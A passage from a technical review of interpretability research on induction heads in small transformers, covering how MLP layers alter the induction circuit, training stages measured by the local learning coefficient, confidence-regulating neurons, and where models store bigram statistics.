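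The head's reversed effect could arise because the score is a difference between two losses. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, for a score of −0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 3.10 and 2.65, the score becomes −0.45. The model is worse at both positions but appears to learn more from context. It is unknown whether this happened in the six-layer model.

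The odd head in the six-layer attention-only model fails the tests for induction but has a similar effect on predictions, and it appears long after the phase change is over. So the account from two-layer models may be incomplete at six layers even without MLPs, which is supposed to be the simple case where induction heads explain the phase change.

### How Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence

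The group graded each line of evidence separately for two claims: that induction heads produce some in-context learning, and that they produce most of it. The grades for the small models follow.

| Line of evidence | Some: attention-only | Some: with MLPs | Most: attention-only | Most: with MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score change at the same time | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
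| Changing the architecture moves both together | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Removing heads | Strong | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| Explaining how the heads work | Strong | Strong | Weak | No grade |

(The architectural change lets a single layer form induction heads.) The two kinds of model get the same grades for the claim that induction heads produce some in-context learning. The grades differ only for the claim that the heads produce most of it, and only in the two lines of evidence that depend on analysing the model's internal workings.

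The "strong" grade for explaining how the heads work in models with MLPs seems generous, because the group writes that it could not reverse engineer induction heads in these models. It argues instead from behaviour that a head that finds and copies earlier continuations must help whenever text repeats. This argument is convincing, but it does not identify the circuit.

### What else could explain the similarity

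Each model was trained only once, so the lack of concentrated ablation effects in the four-layer model with MLPs may be due to chance variation between training runs. The same is true of the spike and the two odd heads. The evidence for a shift in the position of the induction heads is slightly stronger, since it appeared in both the five-layer and six-layer models with MLPs.

Models with MLPs also have three times as many layer weights as attention-only models of the same depth, which complicates the comparison, but comparing models of different depths provides a partial check. A three-layer attention-only model and a one-layer model with an MLP both have about 7.1 million layer weights, yet only the attention-only model goes through the phase change. Whether a phase change happens therefore depends on the number of attention layers, not the number of weights. This check can't settle the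 smaller differences, because models with equal numbers of layer weights differ too much in depth. For example, a six-layer attention-only model has as many layer weights as a two-layer model with MLPs, but a difference between them could not be attributed to the MLPs.

The learning-rate warm-up may also explain the similar timing, because all the models had the same warm-up and it ended during the phase change. The warm-up cannot be the only cause of the phase change, since the one-layer models had it too and went through no phase change, but it could have determined when the change happened. If models with MLPs would otherwise form induction heads earlier or later than attention-only models, a shared period of small updates might hide the difference. Training on the same text in the same order could have a similar effect, although the runs on books make it unlikely that a particular stretch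 of text set off the change.

Olsson and colleagues also raise the deeper concern that the phase change might be the point at which a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and other mechanisms that form at the same time could account for part of the improvement. They worried about this more for large models, which have room for more such mechanisms. Later studies of a small attention-only model give some support to the idea.

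### Finer stages in an attention-only model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a two-layer attention-only model into five stages. The model is smaller than those of Olsson and colleagues. It has a width of 256, eight heads per layer, a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and about 3.4 million weights. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, with a constant learning rate.

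They found the stages by tracking the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss. It is defined using the region of weight settings near the current one whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to some power λ, and λ is the coefficient. For example, if a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can take any value and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A lower coefficient means that more of the weights can change freely, and one can also read it as a sign of a simpler model.

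Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They placed a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off. The definition strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training has not reached, and the exact boundaries depend on how much the curve is smoothed. They therefore checked the stages against separate measures of what the model and its heads were doing. The token counts in the table below follow from the batch size of 100 passages of 1,024 tokens.

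| Stage | Steps | Billions of tokens | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | 0–0.09 | Predictions approach bigram statistics |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts using position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | Induction heads form and the in-context learning score improves |
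| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.1 | No clear further change |

By the end of the first stage, at step 900, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for matching bigram statistics. A one-layer attention-only model reached the same point at the same step, and then also began to use position and learn common sequences. The second layer makes a clear difference only later. This fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that the loss of deeper models separates from that of a one-layer model at the phase change.

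Induction heads formed without any warm-up, so warm-up is not necessary for them, at least in an attention-only model. They also formed after a similar number of tokens as in the models of Olsson and colleagues. This may be a coincidence, because each training step covered only a tenth as many tokens, so the smaller model had been updated about ten times as often by then.

The circuit also starts to develop before the abrupt change in the in-context learning score. The heads that would become the previous-token and induction heads began to compose during the second stage, when neither the attention patterns nor the outputs showed any measurable sign of induction. Previous-token attention then rose through the third and fourth stages, and prefix matching rose in the fourth. This order makes sense, since an induction head depends on the previous-token head.

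The local learning coefficient fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler while its previous-token heads were developing. This drop remains unexplained, though Hoogland and colleagues suspect that interactions between heads caused it.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five different random starting points and data orders. The first four stages appeared in every run, and the last stage split further in three of them. Olsson and colleagues did not repeat the training of their twelve models in this way, but the five runs cover only one architecture. Hoogland and colleagues did not study language models with MLP layers. They did train a small transformer with MLPs, but on a synthetic regression task, so the results can't be compared directly.

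### Two induction heads and a second circuit

The same model has two induction heads, and they do not develop together. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the measure to cover one head at a time by changing only that head's weights. They could also calculate it on a particular kind of text.

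At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. This suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Ablations supported the idea, since the predictions that worsened most without this head tended to involve punctuation and special characters. In-context learning also developed at different times in the two heads, so the smooth improvement in the model's overall score combines at least two separate developments.

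Wang and colleagues also found a second circuit that connects the two layers. Most heads in this model mainly store common token sequences, sometimes with gaps, and are not previous-token or induction heads. In both layers, these heads seem to learn simple sequences independently until about the end of the third stage. The first-layer heads then lose some of what they have stored and begin to supply information to the second-layer heads, which learn harder patterns such as closing nested brackets.

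Several kinds of measurement support this. K-composition between these heads in the two layers starts to rise in the fourth stage, when induction heads form. One second-layer head specialises in matching brackets. When the experimenters disrupted only the information this head receives from the sequence-storing heads in the first layer, its predictions on nested brackets became worse. This effect appeared at the point in training when they expected the change of role. At the end of training, the same disruption had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

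Even in an attention-only model with sixteen heads, a different mechanism that needs two layers starts to form during the same period as induction heads. This is a small example of Olsson and colleagues' concern that similar timing alone cannot show that induction heads produce all of the improvement. Ablations provide the missing evidence in attention-only models, but they are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, so the uncertainty is greater there.

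All three papers on these finer stages draw their main results from a single architecture. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the same two-layer model, with the same two induction heads, and adds three training runs with different starting weights and data orders.

### Later measurements in models with MLPs

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks induction scores through the training of seven models from Pythia, a family of public language models with MLP layers and saved training snapshots. Using eight snapshots of each model, it finds that induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rise sharply and then level off or fall slightly. Each step covers about two million tokens, so the heads emerge at about 2 billion tokens, within the range that Olsson and colleagues gave for their small models.

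The study measures in-context learning by few-shot accuracy, which starts to improve at about the same time as induction heads appear and continues to rise gradually throughout training. The score used by Olsson and colleagues also starts to improve then, but it stays flat after the phase change. The phase change therefore can't account for everything people mean by in-context learning.

With only eight snapshots per model, the study cannot show how abrupt the change is. It also averages the scores of the top 2% of heads at each snapshot, and these may not be the same heads each time, so a stable average could hide a steady replacement of old induction heads by new ones.

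*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of average but also traces individual heads. One of its models starts with four layers and grows deeper during training by duplicating existing layers. The twelve strongest induction heads in the final model descend from four heads in the four-layer model. Most of them come from heads that already performed induction early in training, while two come from heads that scored low at first and developed later. In this model, at least, early induction heads persist and keep developing after the model grows. Copying whole layers makes this more likely than in a model of fixed depth, because each copy starts with a working head.

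Both studies confirm that induction heads appear early and suddenly in models with MLPs. Neither was designed to compare models with and without MLPs, so they cannot show whether removing the MLP layers would have changed the timing. Testing that would take several runs of each architecture, with a constant learning rate or a warm-up that ends well before the heads form.

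## How MLP layers change the induction circuit

In a model with MLP layers, attention heads still have to find the earlier A and copy the B that followed it. But the MLP layers can change the vectors those heads compare, whether a head attends to a match, how the copied token reaches the logits, and how confident the final prediction is.

### Evidence from the weights that the circuit is the same

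Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in models with MLPs by their behaviour, but they also took one measurement based mostly on the weights. They used it to look for the K-composition term of the two-layer circuit, whose matching matrix is W = W_Eᵀ M P W_E. For each head, they calculated W with each head in the earlier layers as the possible source of P. They weighted each W by the earlier head's average attention to the previous token on a sample text, then took the trace of the sum.

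The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Each diagonal entry of W is a token's score against itself, so a large positive trace suggests that the head attends to positions where the preceding token is the same as the current one. Unlike the prefix-matching score, the trace is high only if the weights contain a specific route from the token embedding through a previous-token head to the later head's keys.

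The group tracked the trace for every head through training, in models with and without MLPs. They described the results for small models with MLPs as "essentially the same as the attention-only models". The trace is their best evidence that the two kinds of model share a circuit as well as a behaviour.

A head can have a large trace even if it cannot tell tokens apart. With three tokens, a matrix whose entries are all 5 has a trace of 15, the same as 5 times the identity matrix, but it gives every pair of tokens the same score. Olsson and colleagues found that the trace agrees well with the prefix-matching score, but they report this check for small attention-only models.

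The trace also leaves out everything that MLP layers add to the queries and keys, so it can show that the simple route exists in a model with MLPs, but not how much of the matching depends on that route. The result is therefore compatible with the group's statement that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in these models.

### How the matching term grows

Suppose that the first attention layer brings in little from other positions. After the first layer, the residual stream at a position with token t then holds an extended embedding,

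e(t) = W_E t + m(t)

where m(t) is the output of the first MLP for that token. Put a previous-token head with OV matrix P in the second layer and an induction head with QK matrix M in the third, and ignore the second layer's MLP. The K-composition score from position i to position j is now e(t(i))ᵀ M P e(t(j−1)), which multiplies out to four terms.

| Part of the query | Part of the key | Term |
|---|---|---|
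| Embedding | Embedding | (W_E t(i))ᵀ M P W_E t(j−1) |
| First MLP | Embedding | m(t(i))ᵀ M P W_E t(j−1) |
| Embedding | First MLP | (W_E t(i))ᵀ M P m(t(j−1)) |
| First MLP | First MLP | m(t(i))ᵀ M P m(t(j−1)) |

The trace covers only the top row, but the other three rows do not make the circuit harder to analyse. The MLP is non-linear, but its input here has only one possible value per vocabulary token. One can therefore run the first layer once for each token, collect the vectors e(t) as the columns of a matrix E, and calculate the full matching table EᵀMPE. This table has the same shape as W, and the same eigenvalue tests apply to it.

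The MLP changes which tokens count as similar. Suppose the embeddings of "cat" and "cats" both have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, and the attention score is 10 times the dot product of the two vectors. The MLP then adds a vector of length 1 to each embedding, at right angles to both embeddings, and layer normalisation shrinks the results back to length 1.

| What the MLP adds | Score of "cat" with "cat" | Score of "cat" with "cats" | Ratio of attention weights |
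|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Vectors at right angles to each other | 10 | 4 | 403 |
| The same vector for both words | 10 | 9 | 2.7 |

The MLP can therefore make the same induction head stricter about exact tokens or more tolerant of related ones.

The analysis becomes much harder when the MLP's input includes information from other positions. In a two-layer model, the previous-token head has to be in the first attention layer, which comes before any MLP. The first MLP at position j then receives both the current token and a copy of the preceding one, and its output n(t(j), t(j−1)) can depend on the pair in a way that is not a sum of two separate parts. With the other heads left out, the terms that matter for induction become

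[W_E t(i) + n(t(i), t(i−1))]ᵀ M [P W_E t(j−1) + n(t(j), t(j−1))]

A complete table would now need a row and a column for every pair of tokens, or about 4.3 billion of each for the 65,536-token vocabulary that Olsson and colleagues used. Each additional attention layer adds more context to the MLPs' input.

### Whether trained models use an extended embedding

Language models build something like e(t). In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. They used activations on 100 million tokens to search for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in all five models. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their threshold for universality.

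The most common type was the unigram neuron, which responds to a particular word or part of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers. Several often respond to the same token, and some distinguish, for example, between "on" as a word and "on" inside a longer word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses them to make an "extended" embedding with more capacity than the original. A subtype, the alphabet neuron, responds most to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. The MLP can thus group tokens as well as separate them, as in the table above. However, the researchers did not trace these neurons into the queries or keys of induction heads.

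*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested which token information induction heads read, but in a two-layer attention-only model. Path patching is a simpler form of Redwood's causal scrubbing. The experimenters feed unrelated text through every path that a theory treats as unimportant, then measure how much the loss on each token changes.

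They applied this to two induction heads, using the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web pages. A theory in which the queries depend only on the current token's embedding explained 48.7% of the heads' effect. Also allowing first-layer heads to pass on the same token raised this to 72.6%, and the same change for the values raised their figure from 64.1% to 86.2%. The minimal circuit as a whole explained only 28.2%. The final version, which also included longer matches and a tendency to repeat earlier tokens regardless of context, explained 73.5%.

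Induction heads therefore read an extended embedding even in a model without MLPs. An MLP that depends only on the current token adds to this embedding, and it can do so non-linearly, unlike a head attending to its own position.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 completes number ranges, but they left the MLPs intact. To measure the extended matching term in GPT-2, one would have to replace the first MLP's output with its value on an unrelated text, but only where that output enters the induction heads' queries and keys.

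### Keys in a full language model

There is better evidence about the key side of the circuit in GPT-2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". At the second "Ben", two heads attend to the token after the first "Ben". The researchers looked for previous-token heads that supply these two heads' keys and found heads that attend mainly to the previous token. On repeated random tokens, the two later heads showed both prefix matching and copying. These results show that K-composition is not limited to attention-only models, but they do not rule out the position-based mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

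MLP layers may give an induction head's keys a second source of information about the preceding token. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, most common in layers 4 to 6, that respond to the previous token, for example to whether it contained a comma. Attention heads must first have brought this information to the neuron's position. A later induction head could then receive it both directly from a previous-token head and from neurons that have processed that head's output. If an experimenter removes only the direct route, the route through the neurons may still support the match. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such redundancy complicates ablation studies, though they did not test this on induction heads.

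### How a head switches off

Induction heads that find no match attend mostly to the start token, even in attention-only models. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for a task in which a model should act only when a trigger appears. A single layer of softmax attention can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on one fixed token wherever there is no trigger. With ReLU in place of softmax, the model can solve the task without doing this. Induction heads therefore attend to the start token because of softmax, not because of MLP layers.

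MLP layers can influence when a head rests, that is, puts most of its attention on the start token. A neuron can add a vector to the residual stream that, after passing through the head's query matrix, has a high dot product with the start token's key. Suppose a matching token scores 5, three other tokens score 0 and the start token scores 2. The matching token gets 93.5% of the attention. If a neuron raises the start token's score by 5, the matching token gets only 11.9% and the start token gets 87.9%. The relative weights of the matching token and the other three stay the same, but the head's output is about an eighth as strong, assuming the start token contributes nothing.

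Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that work this way. For the median head, the output from attending to the start token was 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to it nearly switches the head off. They deleted one layer-4 neuron's contribution to the input of one layer-5 head, at the current position only. When the neuron had been active, this reduced the head's attention to the start token and made the head's output larger. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off.

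They do not identify any of these heads as induction heads. A later paper with a similar title, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that universal neurons appear early in training, are stable afterwards and affect predictions much more than other neurons do. But it treats universal neurons as one group, so its results are weak evidence about the ones that control attention.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that induction heads in full models (GPT-2, Pythia and Llama) have a resting state on ordinary text, in which they attend almost entirely to the first token. When the input is a random sequence that repeats, their attention to the token predicted by induction reaches 84% to 93% in the second copy. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes similar resting behaviour in heads that apply a pattern to a function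 instead of a token.

Neither result requires a controlling neuron. A good enough match can get a higher attention score than the start token without one, as it does in attention-only models. A neuron could still help by keeping a head off after a match that is likely to mislead, but showing this would require deleting such a neuron's input to a known induction head.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* also argues that fixed measurements of the weights cannot single out induction heads, because what distinguishes them appears only on suitable input. This is a reason for caution about the trace, although the trace uses the weights of earlier heads and their attention on a sample text as well as the head's own weights.

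### What happens to the copied token

In a standard transformer layer, the MLP comes after the attention heads, so even an induction head in the last layer has an MLP between it and the unembedding. In an attention-only model, the output of a last-layer head goes straight to the unembedding. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models that Olsson and colleagues examined, most induction heads are in the first half of the layers, so many MLP layers can process their output.

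*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes how attention heads can help predict a token through MLP neurons. It studies next-token neurons, whose output weights line up with the embedding of a particular token, in GPT-2 Large and other models. If the output of an earlier attention head has a high dot product with such a neuron's input weights, the head activates the neuron, which then helps predict that token. An induction head that copies "sat" could raise the logit for "sat" both directly and through a next-token neuron for "sat". Because the neuron is non-linear, it might activate when the head copies strongly but not when it copies weakly. The study covers attention heads in general, so it doesn't show how much induction heads rely on this route.

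Later neurons may also work against the copied token. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that raise the logits of a group of related tokens, such as years, become more common after the middle of the model. At the very end, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that lower such logits. These neurons are most active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress, which suggests that they moderate a plausible prediction.

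The output of an induction head can also have a different use. In the example with Anna and Ben, the right answer is not the token that follows the earlier "Ben". *Interpretability in the Wild* proposes that the induction heads give later heads information about where the repeated name first occurred, so that those heads can avoid copying it. The copying score does not measure any of these indirect effects.

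### Lower confidence on repeated text

The best evidence that MLP neurons regulate induction concerns the last step, which sets the confidence of the prediction. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons in the last MLP layer. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy.

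Entropy neurons have large output weights but hardly change the logits directly. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding, and these neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final layer normalisation divides it by a larger number, and all the logits shrink together. The most likely token stays the same, but the model gives it a lower probability.

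For example, suppose that induction gives B a logit of 5 and two other tokens logits of 0, and that the part of the residual stream that affects the logits has length 3. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, which increases the total length to 5. Normalisation then shrinks the logits to three fifths of their previous size, so B's logit falls from 5 to 3.

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
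|---|---|---|
| Logit of B | 5 | 3 |
| Probability of B | 98.7% | 90.9% |
| Loss if B comes next | 0.01 nats | 0.09 nats |
| Loss if one particular other token comes next | 5.01 nats | 3.09 nats |

The neuron makes predictions slightly worse when the text repeats, but improves them by much more when it does not. This could help with phrases such as "Mr Smith … Mr", where a different name may follow.

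Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages of web text and found that four of the six entropy neurons they studied in GPT-2 Small changed their activity substantially in the second copy. They then capped one neuron at a time at its average activation in the first copy. For the most influential neuron, this lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. In the same test on 1,000 natural passages in which a run of six tokens occurred twice, the drop was up to 20%, which is still considerable and a better guide to the effect in ordinary text.

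They also showed that induction heads influence the neuron. They forced the three heads with the highest prefix-matching scores to attend to the first token, individually and together. Doing this to the strongest head cut the neuron's average activation in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Forcing all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Heads in the same layers that normally attend to the first token but do not perform induction had little effect.

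The neuron seems to respond more to repetition itself than to the particular token being copied. When the experimenters replaced the strongest head's output with its average output during repetition, which removes most information about individual tokens, the neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. But adding this average output in the first copy had little effect, so the signal must also depend on something else.

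For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct effect was not especially strong and often had the wrong sign. An attention head in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 had much stronger direct effects. Stolfo and colleagues suspect, from evidence they call preliminary, that these later components turn the induction heads' output into the signal, perhaps by combining it with information from heads that detect repeated tokens.

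Some other neurons instead make the model's predictions more confident on repeated text. In Pythia 410M, the group studied neurons that adjust the logits according to how common each token is. Preventing three of them from becoming more active on repeated text raised the entropy of the model's predictions.

It is also unclear how much of the GPT-2 result applies to other models. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, but layer normalisation accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B and only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, may help create the directions that the unembedding ignores. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and the unembedding's minor directions were weaker in a version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout than in one trained without it.

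This mechanism makes the ablations in the previous section harder to interpret, because the change in loss can combine two effects. Ablating an induction head removes its contribution to predicting the copied token, but may also reduce the activity of neurons that lower confidence. If it does, the remaining prediction becomes more confident, which lowers the loss when the prediction is right and raises it when it is wrong.

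### Matching on meaning

In larger models, induction heads can match different words with related meanings. Olsson and colleagues give examples from a 40-layer model with MLPs and 13 billion parameters. These heads vary in how well they do on the usual tests with random tokens.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
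| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head is in layer 7. When the model reads the same text in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to what should come next. It does this even when the word order changes, so it does more than move forward one token at a time. It does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, though its overall contribution favours the right words. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further, which might also explain the low copying score.

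For the pattern-matching head, they wrote lines using four templates, such as a month followed by an animal or a colour followed by an animal. Each line ended with a colon and a number that identified its template. At the colon after "January bird", the head mostly attended to the number for "April fish" rather than the one for "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it. Matching only the last token would not help, since every number follows a colon. Across similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to correct positions. If the templates are equally common, a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier numbers would put about 25% on correct positions.

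It is reasonable to suspect that the MLP layers produce this abstraction, but this has not been established. At least six of them come before the translation head, and they could give an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors, as in the bottom row of the "cat" and "cats" table. Olsson and colleagues suggest that, unlike the simple circuit, these heads may use more complicated QK terms and may match and copy abstract features that earlier layers have computed. But Olsson and colleagues did not remove or replace the MLPs' contribution to these heads, and they had no attention-only model of similar size for comparison.

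Attention-only models can also match tokens that are not identical. The matching matrix W need not resemble the identity, so it can give a high score to "dog" and "chien". *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) uses a synthetic task that needs this kind of matching. A random sequence ends with a token that corresponds to an earlier one but need not be the same, and the model has to predict the token that followed the earlier one. The small transformers in that experiment have MLPs, but a suitable W could represent the fixed pairs without an MLP.

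Even the pattern-matching example does not require an MLP. Earlier heads could bring the words of each line to its colon and number, and each category match could add 5 to the attention score. "January bird" would then score 10 with "April fish", which matches it on both month and animal, but only 5 with "grey bird", which matches it only on animal. The softmax would strongly favour the right line. MLP layers would have a clearer advantage where the meaning of a word depends on its context, such as "bank" in a text about rivers, because they can turn a combination of words into a new vector instead of adding up separate matches. Replacing the MLPs' input to the queries and keys of the translation and pattern-matching heads could show whether those heads depend on such vectors.

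## Where word statistics are stored, and how this affects when induction heads form

A language model can predict a token using general text statistics stored in its weights, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". It can also use what has already appeared in the passage, as induction heads do.

An attention-only model can store general word statistics only in the direct path W_U W_E and in its attention heads. MLP layers can store them too, which could make induction heads form earlier or later. If MLP layers learn word statistics early, the attention heads may be free to learn induction sooner. But if MLP layers can memorise answers that the context also provides, induction heads have less loss left to reduce, and may form later or not at all.

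### What full models keep in their MLP layers

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a trained model that still predicts bigram statistics. They kept the weights of Pythia and GPT-2 models fixed and trained a mask that retains some weights and sets the rest to zero. They did not mask the embeddings, the unembedding or the normalisation weights. In every model, whatever its size, keeping about 10 million weights was enough for the masked model's losses on individual tokens to have a correlation above 0.95 with those of a bigram table. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959.

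The first MLP layer holds more of these weights than any other part of the model. By the end of training, MLP layers hold 82.1% of the subnetwork in Pythia 1B, and attention layers hold 17.9%. MLP layers have two thirds of the layer weights, so a large share is expected. The concentration in the first MLP layer is more informative, because an even spread over the model's 16 layers would put only about 4% in each MLP.

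Without the subnetwork, the full model produces incoherent text that repeats a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same layers has almost no effect. However, the first MLP also dominates when Chang and Bergen train a mask on a randomly initialized model, so its prominence must be partly due to the architecture or the method of finding the mask.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which helps explain why it needs its first MLP for bigrams even though it has a direct path. Apart from normalisation, the direct path gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", so another component has to supply the word order. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia has separate matrices and its bigram statistics are also concentrated in the first MLP.

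### Freezing one kind of layer

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) tested the division of labour by freezing parts of small transformers at their random starting values and training the rest. Two of the tasks need information from the context. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 random pairs and must then give the partner of one item. The k-hop task chains several induction steps together. For the sequence "adcada", the first step goes from the final "a" to "d", and the second goes from that "d" to "c". A separate memorisation task has 262,144 random associations that never appear in the context.

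| Weights trained | k-hop induction | Retrieval | Memorisation | Bits memorised per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| All except MLPs | 99.89% | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| All except queries and keys | 96.73% | 97.01% | 69% | 2.25 |

Freezing the MLPs hardly affects the induction tasks but badly damages memorisation. It also halves the number of trainable weights, but this loss of capacity does not fully explain the damage, because each remaining weight also stores less (last column). These models are not attention-only, since a frozen MLP still applies a random non-linear function. Weights outside the MLPs can also memorise, since memorisation still reached 19% with the MLPs frozen.

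Results for memorising whole passages are similar. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes further training of Pythia 160M with its attention weights frozen. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model memorised 40 of its tokens on average, about 80% as many as with all weights trainable. The paper concludes that MLP layers are strictly necessary for such memorisation. That may be true of Pythia, but its MLP layers have twice as many weights as its attention layers, and the model had learned to rely on them from the start. An attention-only model could have learned to memorise in another way.

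### A task with both kinds of statistics

*Birth of a Transformer* tracks both kinds of learning in one model by using sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's plays. A few characters are triggers, and within a sequence, the same output character always comes right after a given trigger. For example, if "a" is a trigger, "k" might come after every "a" in one sequence and "s" in another. The triggers either stay the same throughout training or change from sequence to sequence.

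An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer and MLPs learned to predict the outputs after their first appearance. Its accuracy was over 99% with fixed triggers and 95% with changing ones, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model. The induction head responded only to the triggers when they were fixed, but to any repeated character when they changed.

The researchers then simplified the model to see what each matrix learned. They froze the embeddings, the unembedding and several attention matrices at random values, and replaced the MLPs with one matrix, W_F, after the second attention layer. This left four matrices to train.

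| Matrix | What it has to learn |
|---|---|
| W_F | Which characters usually follow the current one |
| W_O² | To raise the logit of the character that the second head attends to |
| W_K² | To match the current trigger with the copy that the previous-token head has moved forward |
| W_K¹ | To attend to the previous position |

Each matrix can store its associations as a sum of terms α v uᵀ, where u is an input vector, v is its associated output vector, and α is the strength of the link. Random 128-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, with dot products of magnitude around 0.09, so multiplying the matrix by an input vector mainly retrieves the outputs linked to that input. For W_F, the ideal strength of the link from character i to character j is the logarithm of the probability that j follows i.

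When all four matrices train together, W_F learns the bigram statistics first and the induction head takes longer to form. The current character reaches W_F intact, so its link to the next character is easy to detect. The attention heads start by averaging over the whole sequence, so the useful character is only a small part of what they output.

In separate runs, the researchers tested the order in which the attention matrices learn. They removed W_F, counted only the loss on repeated trigger outputs, and froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations. W_K¹ and W_K² learned nothing until W_O² had learned to copy. W_O² could learn alone because the average it receives always includes the right output character, while other characters may be missing. W_K² then learned more easily with W_K¹ frozen than W_K¹ did with W_K² frozen. Learning therefore starts at the output and works back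 towards the input, although the previous-token head acts first in the finished circuit.

### What the proof assumes about W_F

*Birth of a Transformer* proves that one gradient step on each of W_O², W_K² and W_K¹, in that order, can give them the associations they need. The proof assumes wide vectors, unlimited data and a simplified architecture without W_F. The stated reason for omitting W_F is that it would quickly learn the bigram statistics, after which errors at the triggers would dominate the loss.

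This assumes that W_F finishes learning before the induction head starts to form, and that the two do not interfere afterwards. Neither is exactly true in the experiments. Late in training, W_F and W_O² both drift away from the associations that the theory predicts, perhaps because W_F starts to use the induction head's output as well. The proof also makes every character equally likely to follow every other, apart from the trigger, so W_F would have no bigram statistics to learn even if it were present. The theorem therefore shows how an induction head can form once word statistics no longer need to be learned, but not whether storing them in a feed-forward layer makes the head form sooner.

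W_F also differs from an MLP in being linear, so its path to the logits is the table W_U W_F W_E, which has the same form as the direct path W_U W_E. W_F learns the bigrams because the frozen embeddings prevent the direct path from learning them. With trained embeddings, an attention-only model could learn them in the direct path, without any feed-forward layer. The researchers repeated the experiment with a real MLP, trained embeddings and layer normalisation, and saw a similar course of learning. But that model had both a trainable direct path and an MLP, so the run does not separate their contributions.

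### Where the statistics go without an MLP

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) made the two kinds of prediction conflict. The trigger is followed half the time by an output specific to the sequence, as before, and half the time by a noise token that is the same in every sequence. The best prediction gives each a probability of one half. English has similar conflicts, since the word after "gave a book to" may be a name from the story or "the".

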